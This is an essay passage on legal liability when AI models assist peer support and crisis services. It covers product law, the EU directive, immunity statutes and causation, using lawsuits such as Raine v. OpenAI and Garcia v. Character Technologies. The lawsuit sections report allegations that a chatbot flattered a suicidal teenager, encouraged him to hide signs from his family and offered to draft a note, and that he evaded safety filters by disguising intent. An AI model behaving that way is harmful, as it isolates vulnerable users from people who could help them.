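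In the night chat, the model is a component of the platform's software. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a component's supplier is liable if the component itself is defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in integrating it into a product and the combination was defective. A steelmaker isn't liable when someone else builds a bad ladder from sound steel. So if the model received the full conversation but dropped the line about the sister, its maker has a case to answer. If the platform's software cut the line before the model received the conversation, the claim belongs against the platform.

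All this assumes that a chatbot is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating mushrooms they had picked with the help of an encyclopedia. A federal appeals court refused to treat the ideas in the book as a product, though it accepted that aeronautical charts could be one because pilots use them like a compass. A chatbot's bad advice looks more like the ideas in the mushroom book, but its memory, flattering tone and readiness to continue a conversation for hours look more like product design.

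If the product argument fails, claimants can still argue negligence. In the California litigation over social media and young people, a judge rejected the product liability claims in October 2023 but let a negligence claim proceed against all the defendants, according to *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike* (2024). Negligence is harder to win because it requires proof of carelessness, but the court doesn't have to decide whether an app is a product. Claims can also fail because the harm is psychological. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes a federal court in New York that dismissed claims about addiction to a platform because the state's law required a physical injury.

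### The new European directive

The European Union has settled much of this by legislation. Its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) replaces a 1985 law and expressly includes software, whether someone installs it or uses it over the internet. It treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt only if its developers supply it outside commercial activity. The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised harm to psychological health, and a company cannot use its terms of service to exclude liability.

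The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Earlier products stay under the old rules. If a state misses the deadline, an injured person there generally can't use the directive directly against a private company, and judges can interpret existing national law to fit the directive only as far as that law's wording allows. Courts will have to decide when a model that its maker revises every few weeks counts as a new product.

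A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the manufacturer presented it, what use was reasonably foreseeable, whether it can keep learning, and the needs of the people it is meant for. If a product's purpose is to prevent harm, they must also consider its failure to do so. This could matter a good deal in the case of the moderator's blank screen, because the platform's alerts existed only to prevent harm.

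The rules of proof help claimants most. The injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But once they have made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must then presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
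- It obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or foreseeable use.

If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult after disclosure, the claimant may only need to show that a defect, or its connection with the harm, is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. The presumption about safety rules may seldom help users of peer support, since most of the tools probably fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category.

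If the night chat took place in Ireland, the platform would be a manufacturer because it sells the chat software as its own. The model company would be the manufacturer of a component. The charity would be neither unless it put its own name on the software or substantially modified it. A component manufacturer is not liable if the defect came from the design of the finished product or from instructions given by the company that assembled it. It generally can't avoid liability on the ground that the defect arose in a later update if it controlled that update.

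The directive does not treat information as a product, which makes it unclear whether it covers a chatbot's advice. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that, under the old law, wrong advice in an Austrian newspaper did not make the newspaper a defective product. A column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A company whose chatbot gives dangerous advice will presumably cite this case, and the claimant will reply that the advice was produced by software, which is the product.

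### California's rule against blaming the AI

California has dealt with Matthias's gap more directly. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The charity and the platform therefore could not use this defence either.

Under AB 316, a claimant still has to establish a defect, or a duty and a breach of it, before anyone is liable. The statute expressly preserves other defences, including evidence about causation, what the defendant could have foreseen, and the fault of other people. A support network involves many other people, so a company that can't use "the model did it" as a defence can still argue that the charity misused the model, that the volunteer ignored a warning, or that the user's family knew and did nothing.

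### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Carrier Management lists their claims as wrongful death, product liability and negligence. They allege that ChatGPT gave their son practical help with suicide and offered to draft a note.

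Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that they also allege it cut him off from people who might have helped. In an exchange PolitiFact quotes from the court records, ChatGPT wrote that his brother might love him but had "only met the version of you you let him see", and that ChatGPT had seen everything and was still his friend. According to the complaint, he later wrote about leaving a sign in his room so that someone would find it and stop him, and ChatGPT urged him not to leave it. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm.

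OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. It called Adam Raine's death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations* quotes the filing as listing "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" among the possible causes. The company argued that Raine had broken its terms of use and worked around its safety filters by disguising his intentions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. It also said that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to "crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times".

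OpenAI's answer then addressed the rest of his support network. According to Carrier Management, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that in his last weeks and days he told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people, including ones he trusted, "with cries for help, which he said were ignored". The quotation names nobody, but it suggests that other people missed a chance to save him. Relatives who sue after a suicide may have been among the trusted people, so an argument about what caused the death can easily become an accusation against them.

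The evidence for this is what a suicidal teenager typed to a chatbot. He may have described how people responded accurately, or he may have hinted so faintly that nobody understood, or mistaken a distracted reply for indifference. His messages alone can't show which. If the Raines are right that ChatGPT encouraged him to hide things from his family, it may have partly caused the silence around him.

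The same messages can also count against OpenAI. If he told ChatGPT that the people he trusted were ignoring him, OpenAI's software had received information that the referrals were not working. A hundred referrals suggest that the safeguards operated, but also that the software repeatedly detected danger and had nothing better to offer. Trusted Contact became available more than a year after his death, and it is for adults.

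The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and said that OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else", including Adam, for using ChatGPT in the way the company had programmed it to act. The family accuses OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o despite concerns about the model's safety and its tendency to flatter. OpenAI had already conceded part of this, telling the New York Times in a statement quoted by Semafor that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones.

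In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI argues that the complaint quoted only selected parts of the chats. The company gave the court the full transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only some of them sealed. Until a court weighs the transcripts, outsiders have only the parts that each side's lawyers selected.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

An earlier case tested how far up the supply chain a claim can go. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after long conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders, and Google and its parent company. Her claims included product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices, according to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025).

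In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, rather than the ideas its characters expressed. Character.AI had argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech, but Conway said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that it was speech. Both rulings were less final than the headline "product, not speech" suggests.

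Google did not run the app, but Garcia alleged that it had contributed to the underlying model and supplied computing power. Character.AI's founders had worked on language models at Google before they left to start the company. Conway allowed Garcia to argue that Google was liable as a component manufacturer that had substantially participated in integrating its technology into the app. She also allowed the claim that Google had aided and abetted Character.AI's wrongs, a theory that the law firm Anderson Kill summarises as knowingly providing infrastructure and investment despite known risks. Google denied designing or managing the app or any part of it.

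Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026 and did not publish the terms. No jury decided whether the app was defective, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. The Google ruling also poses less of a risk to an ordinary model company, because Garcia alleged unusually close ties between Google and Character.AI. A company that sells the same model to thousands of businesses has usually had no part in what each of them builds.

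### The San Francisco cases

Most of the suits by private individuals against OpenAI are now grouped together. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) records that Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition in February 2026 to coordinate 12 of them, including *Raine*. OpenAI supported the petition and the Raines opposed it. Murphy paused all 12 cases until a coordination judge was in place.

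The families who asked for coordination described the alleged defects in a memorandum to the Superior Court of California. They object that ChatGPT remembers intimate details, imitates human empathy, tends to agree with users, encourages longer conversations, and offers round-the-clock availability "capable of supplanting human relationships". The last objection concerns the whole support network, since the families allege that the product is unsafe partly because it displaces other helpers.

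By July there were about two dozen suits, some of which also named Microsoft, and lawyers expected at least 50. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the judge was beginning to plan litigation that could last for years. More suits were filed in October, including one over Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died after what his family describes as three months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. His lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) stress that he had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. If a court accepts that, OpenAI would find it harder to reuse its defence from the Raine case.

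None of this has yet produced a verdict on whether ChatGPT is defective. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) still described the families as learning whether the law can hold the company responsible. In April, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a separate wrongful death case involving two people. But Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) says he refused because the parallel state case would not resolve every claim, which has little to do with who was at fault.

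States have sued OpenAI as well, Florida in June and eight others on 14 October. The eight mainly accuse the company of advertising a harmful product as safe (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Texas followed with similar claims, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. OpenAI replied that it has industry-leading protections for young users and that no system can be perfect, in a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Consumer protection suits like these can force a company to change its product or advertising without proof of what caused a particular death, but they are a less direct way to compensate an injured person.

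### Section 230 and a model's own words

Section 230 applies only to information that somebody else provided, and it defines a provider of information as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it. A chatbot composes its sentences, so its maker seems at least partly responsible for them. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have both said it was not meant to cover generative AI. The counterargument is that a model rearranges other people's writing in response to what the user typed, and so resembles a search engine. That argument is more persuasive when a tool quotes a forum post, as Reddit Answers roughly did, than when it tells a boy that it understands him better than his brother does.

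In *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, Stan (2026) reported in June that courts had rejected Section 230 as a defense for chatbots. *Garcia* doesn't establish that, because Character.AI's motion to dismiss relied on the First Amendment. No federal appeals court seems to have settled whether Section 230 protects chatbots.

Even where Section 230 applies, it may now be less useful to companies. In August 2026 the appeals court that covers California ruled, in litigation against social media companies, that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Mike Masnick objects on Techdirt's *section 230* page that the law's main value lay in ending bad cases early, before legal bills mounted. A model company can better afford a long case than a volunteer who runs a forum.

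In 2026 the Regional Court of Munich ordered Google to stop its AI-written search summaries from falsely linking two publishers to scams. Techdirt's *liability* page reports that the court treated the summaries as Google's own content because the false connections appeared in none of the linked sources. The order was temporary and concerned damage to reputations, but the reasoning would apply equally to an AI summary of a distressed person's messages.

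### What the companies can fairly say

Model companies have a good objection to answering for harm when somebody else deploys the model. The company in the night chat did not know that a charity would tell volunteers to work from summaries, give one moderator forty chats, or set no clear procedure for hand-offs. It may not have known that the charity existed. The platform told the model what to summarise and how briefly. If it asked for two sentences, the model had to leave something out. Making the model company pay for all the harm would give the platform and the charity less reason to be careful, and might lead the company to ban support services from using its models.

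This objection limits the company's responsibility without removing it. Summarising is one of the most common uses of a language model, and people in distress will write some of the conversations it summarises. The company can foresee this without knowing which charities use its model. It can measure how often the model leaves a warning out of a summary, publish the figure, and tell customers before it changes versions. If it did these things and the platform ignored them, the platform should answer for the omission. If it did none of them, the platform and the charity could only guess at the weaknesses of the tool they relied on.

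The objection does not apply when the company deploys the model itself, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. In such cases, companies rely more on the argument that users hide their intentions. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a claim over a mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. OpenAI also invokes free speech as a defense. The claimant, whose husband was killed, disputes that defense, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

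Users who hide their intentions pose a serious difficulty for this view. Novelists also ask about suicide, and a company that treated every such question as a sign of danger would alert many families needlessly. A user who lies well can deceive even a trained counsellor. But people who disguise dangerous requests tend to use the same few pretexts, such as a story or a school project, and a company with hundreds of millions of users will have seen them all. Under product law, manufacturers generally have to guard against foreseeable misuse. A ban on discussing self-harm in the terms of service suggests that the company foresaw such discussions, so the ban doesn't make them unforeseeable.

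But some people do confide in a chatbot, as Sophie Rottenberg did when she told ChatGPT what she hid from everyone close to her. In some cases, the claimants also allege that the company knew of the danger. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that families of seven victims of a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, sued OpenAI in April 2026 for failing to notify the police about the alleged attacker, and that people who were at the school filed 30 more complaints in September. If a company's reviewers have seen a danger, the company can't plead ignorance, and the dispute is about whether the law required it to tell anyone.

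### A statutory duty of care

American courts could take years to decide whether the company behind a model is liable for harm, and their answers may differ from state to state. OpenAI could cite *Nally*, a California ruling in favour of church counsellors, but those counsellors were pastors who had not designed a product and sold it to millions of people.

Some campaigners want legislators to decide instead. In November 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed that Congress impose a duty of care on the developers and deployers of chatbots. They would have to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors in design, development and operation, test their products for such harm, and publish the results. The group points out that no federal law specifically requires any of this, and that companies can quietly drop voluntary commitments. It cites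 a test by the non-profit Common Sense Media, which found in October that OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for teenagers did not reliably direct users in crisis to a hotline or a professional.

A statutory duty of care would spare claimants from having to argue that an AI system is a product. The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would also settle that question, by declaring AI systems to be products under federal law. A regulator could also enforce a duty of care before anyone was hurt, if Congress gave one the power. However, companies would have little idea what "reasonable" care requires until courts or regulators had applied the word to real cases. Companies might also respond by having their chatbots recite a hotline number as soon as a user sounds sad, which could drive away the people who most need to keep talking.

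The proposal would not have helped the woman in the night chat, because she is an adult. California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, does cover adults. Since January 2026 it has required operators to maintain and publish a procedure for dealing with suicidal users, and it lets people injured by a violation sue. But it doesn't cover a tool that summarises messages for a volunteer, because that tool is not a companion chatbot. A duty covering the summariser would have to apply to components as well as finished chatbots. It could require the model company to test whether the model omits warnings from summaries before selling it for use in support services, disclose the error rate to the platform and the charity, and notify both before changing the model.

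## The view that liability should stay light so that peer support survives

A duty of care encourages helpers to be careful, but they can listen poorly if caution becomes their main concern. Writers in the peer movement, which grew out of campaigns for psychiatric patients' rights in the late 1970s, hold that peer support works because two equals decide together what would help. In their view, helpers who fear blame fall back on scripts, avoid difficult conversations or call the police. Crisis lines and some legislators conclude that the law should protect helpers from lawsuits over honest mistakes.

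### Responsibility in both directions

*Peer Support* (Mead, Hilton and Curtis, 2001) defines peer support as giving and receiving help based on respect, shared responsibility and agreement about what is helpful. Shery Mead, who had directed peer programmes in New Hampshire, built a training method called Intentional Peer Support on this idea. In *Intentional Peer Support* (2014), she tells trainees that the work is not about taking care of someone, and argues that people who have only ever received help lose confidence that they have anything to give.

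Part of sharing responsibility is that both people admit what they can bear. Mead and Hilton (2003), in *Crisis and Connection*, describe someone who feels unable to control her behaviour in a crisis. Her supporter might tell her that it is hard to stay with someone who frightens them. The two then agree, preferably before any crisis, what each will do if this happens, and afterwards they talk about what they learned.

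Mead contrasts this with a call she once made to a crisis hotline, hoping to let off steam before her children came home. She chose her words carefully, but the worker soon began the standard suicide risk questions and never asked what was happening in her life, which included a custody battle. Mead said that she always had suicidal feelings and was calling to stop dwelling on thoughts of self-harm. The worker then asked her to agree to a "safety contract". Mead expected the worker to call the police if she refused, so she agreed, thanked her, and fell apart after hanging up. Anyone auditing the hotline's notes would probably have counted the call as a success. Mead and Hilton write that crisis response at its worst "is controlled by a fear of liability", and a participant in Peng and colleagues' New Jersey workshops thought the same fear makes chat systems call the police.

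This evidence comes mostly from advocates' experience. Mead and Hilton also describe a man who stayed awake for four days in a peer-run respite programme, talking to people who had been through similar things, and left after nine days without extra medication. His case shows that this kind of support can go well, but not how often it does. MacNeil and Mead (2003), in *Discovering the Fidelity Standards of Peer Support in an Ethnographic Evaluation*, studied a peer-run crisis programme for a year, visiting for about a week at a time. They wanted to identify what good peer support consists of, so they did not compare the programme's results with a hospital's.

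Intentional Peer Support calls these relationships "mutually accountable" on its *IPS Approach* page. In Bovens's terms, each person is the other's forum, and can ask for reasons and leave if the answers are bad enough. This suits people who will meet again, but Daniel and the woman in the night chat were strangers who exchanged messages for twenty minutes, and the injury ended any chance of working out together what had gone wrong. A language model can't take on its half of this relationship either, because it has no recovery of its own to share. Mead's complaint about the hotline worker would also apply to Daniel, who softened somebody else's words when he could have spoken from experience.

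### Emergency help without consent

The movement's sharpest dispute with mainstream crisis services is over "active rescue", which means sending police or an ambulance to someone who has not agreed to it. Stand with Trans' *Trans Lifeline Library* distinguishes services that never do this, whatever the caller's age, from those that make exceptions when a child or a third party is in danger.

Trans Lifeline, a phone line whose operators are all transgender, calls the authorities only if the caller asks, if there is a credible threat to somebody else, or if child abuse laws require it. Its *Why No Non-consensual Intervention?* explains that armed police sometimes hurt or kill people in distress, that an ambulance bill can push a poor caller into homelessness, and that a visit from the emergency services can reveal to a family that a young person is transgender. Many callers also told the service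 that they would not discuss even ordinary matters without a promise that nobody would send the police. Trans Lifeline's *Crisis Hotlines & Transgender Callers* (2023) adds that most hotlines' policies forbid staff to tell callers when responders are on their way.

The organisation surveyed about 800 transgender Americans in October 2015. About 70 per cent had never called a suicide hotline, and over half of those said they felt unsafe doing so in a crisis. Around a quarter of all respondents had dealt with police or emergency staff because of a crisis call, and one in five had been held involuntarily in psychiatric care. Since only about 30 per cent had ever called a hotline, that quarter probably includes people whose relative or neighbour made the call. The survey is better evidence of people's fear of hotlines than of how often hotlines send the police.

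The 988 Lifeline, the US national crisis line, concedes many of these harms in *Why might the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline utilize any sort of intervention* (2024): police can injure or kill people in crisis, involuntary treatment can cause trauma and debt, and the experience can deter people from seeking help again. Since 2024 it has required its centres to look for alternatives before calling 911, but it still expects counsellors to call when danger is imminent and they can't agree on a less invasive plan with the caller. It argues that suicidal people usually remain ambivalent, that extreme distress narrows the options they can see, and that someone who rings a suicide prevention line may partly want to be stopped.

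Neither organisation compares similar callers with and without forced intervention. Even a good comparison would miss people who never rang because they feared forced intervention. 988's argument is strongest for a caller who has already overdosed and is losing consciousness, and much weaker for someone who, like Mead, has lived with suicidal thoughts for years and wants to talk about them.

Lighter liability might not settle the matter. The 988 Lifeline justifies its policy as a way to save lives rather than to avoid lawsuits, and Trans Lifeline has followed its own rule since it opened, despite any legal risk. Trans Lifeline also tells callers what it will do, so they have little reason to rely on a rescue, whereas the charity that runs the night chat had invited its users to expect one.

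### Laws that protect the helper

Good Samaritan laws protect people who give emergency help without pay, and a few also cover help given by talking. The Utah Code's *Immunity for providing assistance in a suicide emergency* shields people from liability when they offer free help or advice in good faith during a suicide emergency, unless they were grossly negligent or caused the emergency. In 1971, the Alaska Legislature extended the state's rule to emotional crises with *An Act Relating to civil liability for giving counseling or advice*.

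These laws fit a forum member who recognises a frightening post and answers it clumsily, but they fit Daniel less well. He thought he was talking about work and sleep, so a court might decide that he was not giving emergency help.

Other states protect crisis-line workers. The Tennessee Code's *Liability of counselor for suicide or attempted suicide of person counseled* (2019) covers counsellors at nonprofit centres that rely at least partly on volunteers. While they act within their assigned duties, they are not civilly or criminally liable for a caller's suicide or attempted suicide. Counsellors who are not professionals qualify only if professionals guide or supervise them, which would exclude many peer-run groups.

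Washington protects crisis centres as well as their staff. But under the Revised Code of Washington's *National 988 system*, the immunity for decisions about sending a crisis team applies only when staff act in good faith and follow officially approved procedures. A worker who departs from those procedures because a caller begs her not to send anyone could lose that immunity. The law therefore gives helpers a reason to follow the kind of script the peer movement wanted to free them from.

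Nebraska's immunity is weaker than it sounds. The Nebraska Revised Statutes' *988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline; immunity from liability* (2024) withdraws it for a "failure to use reasonable care", which is roughly what a claimant must already prove in a negligence case.

The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 2145* (2025) is simpler. It removes liability for damages except for gross negligence or wilful and wanton misconduct, and it passed the two chambers 47–0 and 90–0. Dave Thompson's *Legislative Committee considering liability protections* (2024) reports that FirstLink, the nonprofit that answers 988 calls in the state, asked for protection after consulting lawyers and its insurer. The sponsor, Senator Kristin Roers, said that a family could not sue a worker who had done everything their training allowed, but that a worker who encouraged a suicide would have no protection.

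### Whether lawsuits deter helpers

The evidence offered for such laws is thin. The Volunteer Protection Act includes a congressional finding that lawsuits deter volunteers, but Johansen (1998), in *New Legal Protection for Volunteers*, doubted soon afterwards that anyone knew the size of the problem. Courts had published very few opinions in suits against volunteers, and the outrageous awards in the news were eight to ten years old. More typical cases may have ended in confidential settlements, and insurers generally would not release their figures.

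FirstLink's director, Jennifer Illich, told North Dakota senators that immunity was critical to her team's "confidence and resilience". She gave no figures for lawsuits or resignations in her written testimony. The *2025 Senate Standing Committee Minutes* show that the committee closed the hearing after eleven minutes and approved the bill 7–0. Washington State's health agency predicted in *Crisis worker liability protection* that crisis centres without immunity might turn more people away.

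A volunteer who has heard of even one lawsuit may decide that a night shift isn't worth the risk. NEDA's vice-president cited the responsibility that untrained volunteers carried as a reason for closing its helpline, though the staff attributed the closure to their union drive. If her account is right, the organisation itself was worried, and immunity for the volunteers alone might not have kept the helpline open.

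### The Illinois exemption

Illinois exempts peer support from its rules on AI. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, Public Act 104-0054, took effect in August 2025 and forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for administration and supporting tasks such as note-keeping, provided they retain "full responsibility for all interactions, outputs, and data use". They may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, detect emotions, or produce treatment plans that they have not reviewed and approved. The state can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation.

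The Act exempts peer support from its restrictions and penalties. It defines peer support as services from "individuals with lived experience of mental health conditions or recovery from substance use", intended to offer encouragement, understanding and guidance "without clinical intervention". An injured user can still sue a peer supporter for negligence under the ordinary law.

If the night chat took place in Illinois, Daniel would seem to qualify, because he has had depression and was offering encouragement. The definition does not mention the tools a supporter uses, and no other part of the Act restricts AI in peer support. On the wording alone, he would be allowed to send a model's draft, edited or not.

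A regulator could still argue that a person "provides" a service only by contributing something of substance. On that reading, a volunteer who sends drafts unread is delivering a company's product, and the exemption should not apply. The Act also does not define "clinical intervention", so it is unclear whether a draft containing a diagnosis or a treatment technique would count as one. In *An Illinois AI therapy ban*, the blogger levon003, who stresses not being a lawyer, concludes that language models can still write peer advice in online communities. But levon003 also admits to having no idea what "without clinical intervention" means for a service like 7 Cups.

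The exemption has some odd results. An Illinois psychologist probably could not use the draft that Daniel sent, because the Act does not let professionals use AI for therapeutic communication, which it defines to include offering reassurance or empathy to someone in distress. Volunteers who have never been ill fall outside the definition of peer support, though many helplines rely on them. Their charity would have to argue that listening is not therapy, and the Act defines therapy broadly enough to include services that "improve" a person's mental health.

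A model that replies alone has a much weaker claim to the exemption because it is not an individual with lived experience, even if it presents itself as one. It may still be legal, because the ban covers only therapy. The company could say that it sells companionship, or rely on a separate exemption for publicly available self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy. Whether a program that holds a conversation counts as "materials" is debatable.

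### What later states did

Seven states now ban AI therapy chatbots, according to Ruder's *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (2026). Illinois and Nevada acted in 2025, and Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont followed in 2026. Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) notes that the bans rest largely on states' power to license mental health professionals. They are therefore poorly suited to peer support, where most helpers are unlicensed.

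Unlike Illinois, Colorado protects certain tools because of what they do, regardless of who is helping. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *HB26-1195* (2026), using a tool is not an unfair or deceptive trade practice if the tool doesn't diagnose or treat mental disorders, clearly discloses that it is no substitute for clinical care, and offers one of the listed types of support, such as self-help, coaching or help finding services. A company could use this protection without involving any human peers.

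The definition of mental health services in the Vermont General Assembly's *H.816* (2026) excludes religious counselling but does not mention peer support. It includes "ongoing recovery support", which is much of what peer specialists do. However, it covers only services that a mental health professional provides, so an unlicensed volunteer may well fall outside it.

### Protecting the person but not the product

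The main objection to light liability is that companies could use protections meant for volunteers to avoid liability themselves. Suppose a company can't lawfully sell a therapy chatbot in Illinois. It offers the same model to a charity, whose volunteers have all had depression, and shows them finished replies to approve, one every ten seconds. The company and the charity can now call the service peer support. If a reply injures someone, the company can argue that the volunteer chose to send it, while the volunteer has immunity for an honest mistake. Elish worried that the nearest human would be blamed for a machine's failure. Here the legal claim would also fall on that human, whose immunity might leave the injured person with no compensation.

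Some crisis-line laws may already limit the liability of AI suppliers. North Dakota's immunity covers any "person employed or contracted" to provide a behavioural health service, "or any other service", through 988. In legislation, "person" often includes companies, so a software supplier with a contract might claim the immunity. A court could well refuse, because the bill's title refers only to employees. The Code of Virginia's *Liability for emergency calls to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* explicitly protects telephone companies from liability for how they handle calls to the crisis line, unless they were grossly negligent or committed wilful misconduct. A model company's role is different, though, because it supplies some of the words in the conversation instead of only carrying them.

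Legislators could answer the objection by protecting the people who give help while keeping the companies that supply the technology liable. Alabama does this for defibrillators. Its statute, reproduced in Recreation Law's *Good Samaritan Laws by state*, protects an unpaid rescuer who uses the device in good faith but not the companies that design, make or sell it. A law for peer support could likewise limit immunity to human beings and expressly exclude anyone who supplies software. It should also stop a supplier from using a volunteer's immunity as its own defence.

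Alabama's Volunteer Service Act, which appears in TFAH's *Legal preparedness law review of state statutes and codes*, protects the volunteer but lets the injured person hold the organisation responsible for the volunteer's negligence. This seems fair to the user, but it may bring back the problem Mead described. A charity's insurer will want scripts and risk questions, and the charity will train its volunteers to use them. Mead and Hilton recognised that workers fear a supervisor's reprimand as well as a lawsuit. Immunity for the charity would ease that pressure, but it would also remove a reason to staff the night shift properly. A cap on damages, or public insurance for small services, might be a better compromise.

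Holding the model company liable could affect the drafts in a similar way. If it leads the company to fill them with hotline numbers, a tired volunteer who sends such a draft is following a script even though nobody ordered it. The charity could reduce this risk by having volunteers write their own replies and using the model only to point out lines they may have missed, such as the woman's goodbye to her sister.

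## The view that all contributors answer together, and how shares would be set

Immunity for volunteers would leave the woman in the night chat with claims against the charity, the platform and the model company. Each could say that another was mostly to blame. She would find it hard to tell who was right, because other people hold the contracts, the software logs and the charity's handbook, and she has only her memory of the chat.

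On the view that all contributors answer together, the injured person shouldn't have to work out how responsibility is divided. Every party whose fault helped to cause the injury is liable to her for all of it, and the parties settle the shares among themselves. They chose to work together, they have the evidence, and most of them have contracts with one another. If one of them has no money, it seems fairer for another party at fault to bear the loss than for a person who did nothing wrong. A party that may have to pay for its partners also has a reason to choose them carefully. For example, before renting out its alert software, the platform might ask how many chats each moderator watches.

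This view is narrower than the one Thompson rejected, which holds a whole group responsible together. Here, a party owes the woman money only if she shows that it was at fault or supplied a defective product, and that its failing was a cause of her injury.

### Whose failing caused the injury

Courts usually start with the "but for" test, under which a failing counts as a cause if the injury would not have happened without it. If an ambulance would have arrived in time, most of the parties in the night chat meet this test. It therefore can't single out one party, which would help the woman's case because the law accepts that one injury can have several causes.

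The but-for test works badly when two failings were each enough to cause the harm. Suppose the moderator was handling so many chats that a warning would have gone unread until morning. The platform can then argue that a working alert would have made no difference, and the charity can argue that a moderator with only ten chats would have received no warning either. Both are right, so under the test neither the failed alert nor the staffing caused the injury, although together they left the woman without help.

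Textbooks illustrate the problem with two fires that merge and burn down a house that either alone would have destroyed. In a 1920 case of this kind, *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway*, the Minnesota Supreme Court held that a railway was liable if its fire was a material or substantial element in the damage. Other American courts developed this into the substantial-factor test. California's standard jury instruction describes a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm and that was more than remote or trivial. A jury applying this test could find that the blank screen and the staffing were both causes, but it would probably not find that the two phrases Daniel softened were.

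The word "substantial" is vague, and the American Law Institute dropped the substantial-factor test from its *Restatement (Third) of Torts*. It returned to the but-for test and added a special rule for causes that would each have been enough alone. That rule works for the two fires, but legal scholars disagree about how to treat two failures to act, such as when a driver never pressed the brakes and the owner had never repaired them. The case of the blank screen and the overstretched moderator raises much the same problem.

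The model company would argue instead that the omission from the summary no longer mattered once Joan had scrolled back and seen the line about the sister. But Joan kept quiet because she thought Daniel had raised the alarm, and Daniel hadn't because he relied on the summary. Courts don't usually excuse an earlier failing just because somebody later made a foreseeable mistake.

Sometimes nobody can prove whose failing it was. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two men hunting quail both fired carelessly towards a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He couldn't show which gun it came from. The Supreme Court of California required each hunter to prove that the shot was not his, and as neither could, both were liable. The same rule could help the woman if the line about her sister vanished somewhere between the platform's software and the model, but only if both companies were careless, as both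 hunters were. If one of them handled the conversation properly, she still needs the records.

### Failures to act

Most of what went wrong in the night chat was a failure to act. The law generally treats a failure to act as a cause only if the party had a duty to act. Otherwise everyone who could have called an ambulance would have caused the injury. The charity probably had such a duty because it had offered emergency help. Joan and the moderator, who provided that help on its behalf, perhaps had one too. The woman's sister probably had no such duty, even though she heard the goodbye.

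A court then has to decide what would have happened if the defendant had taken proper care. In *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1968), a London hospital doctor declined to see a night watchman who was vomiting and told him to go to his own doctor. The man died of arsenic poisoning. The judge found the hospital negligent but not liable, because the man would have died even with proper treatment.

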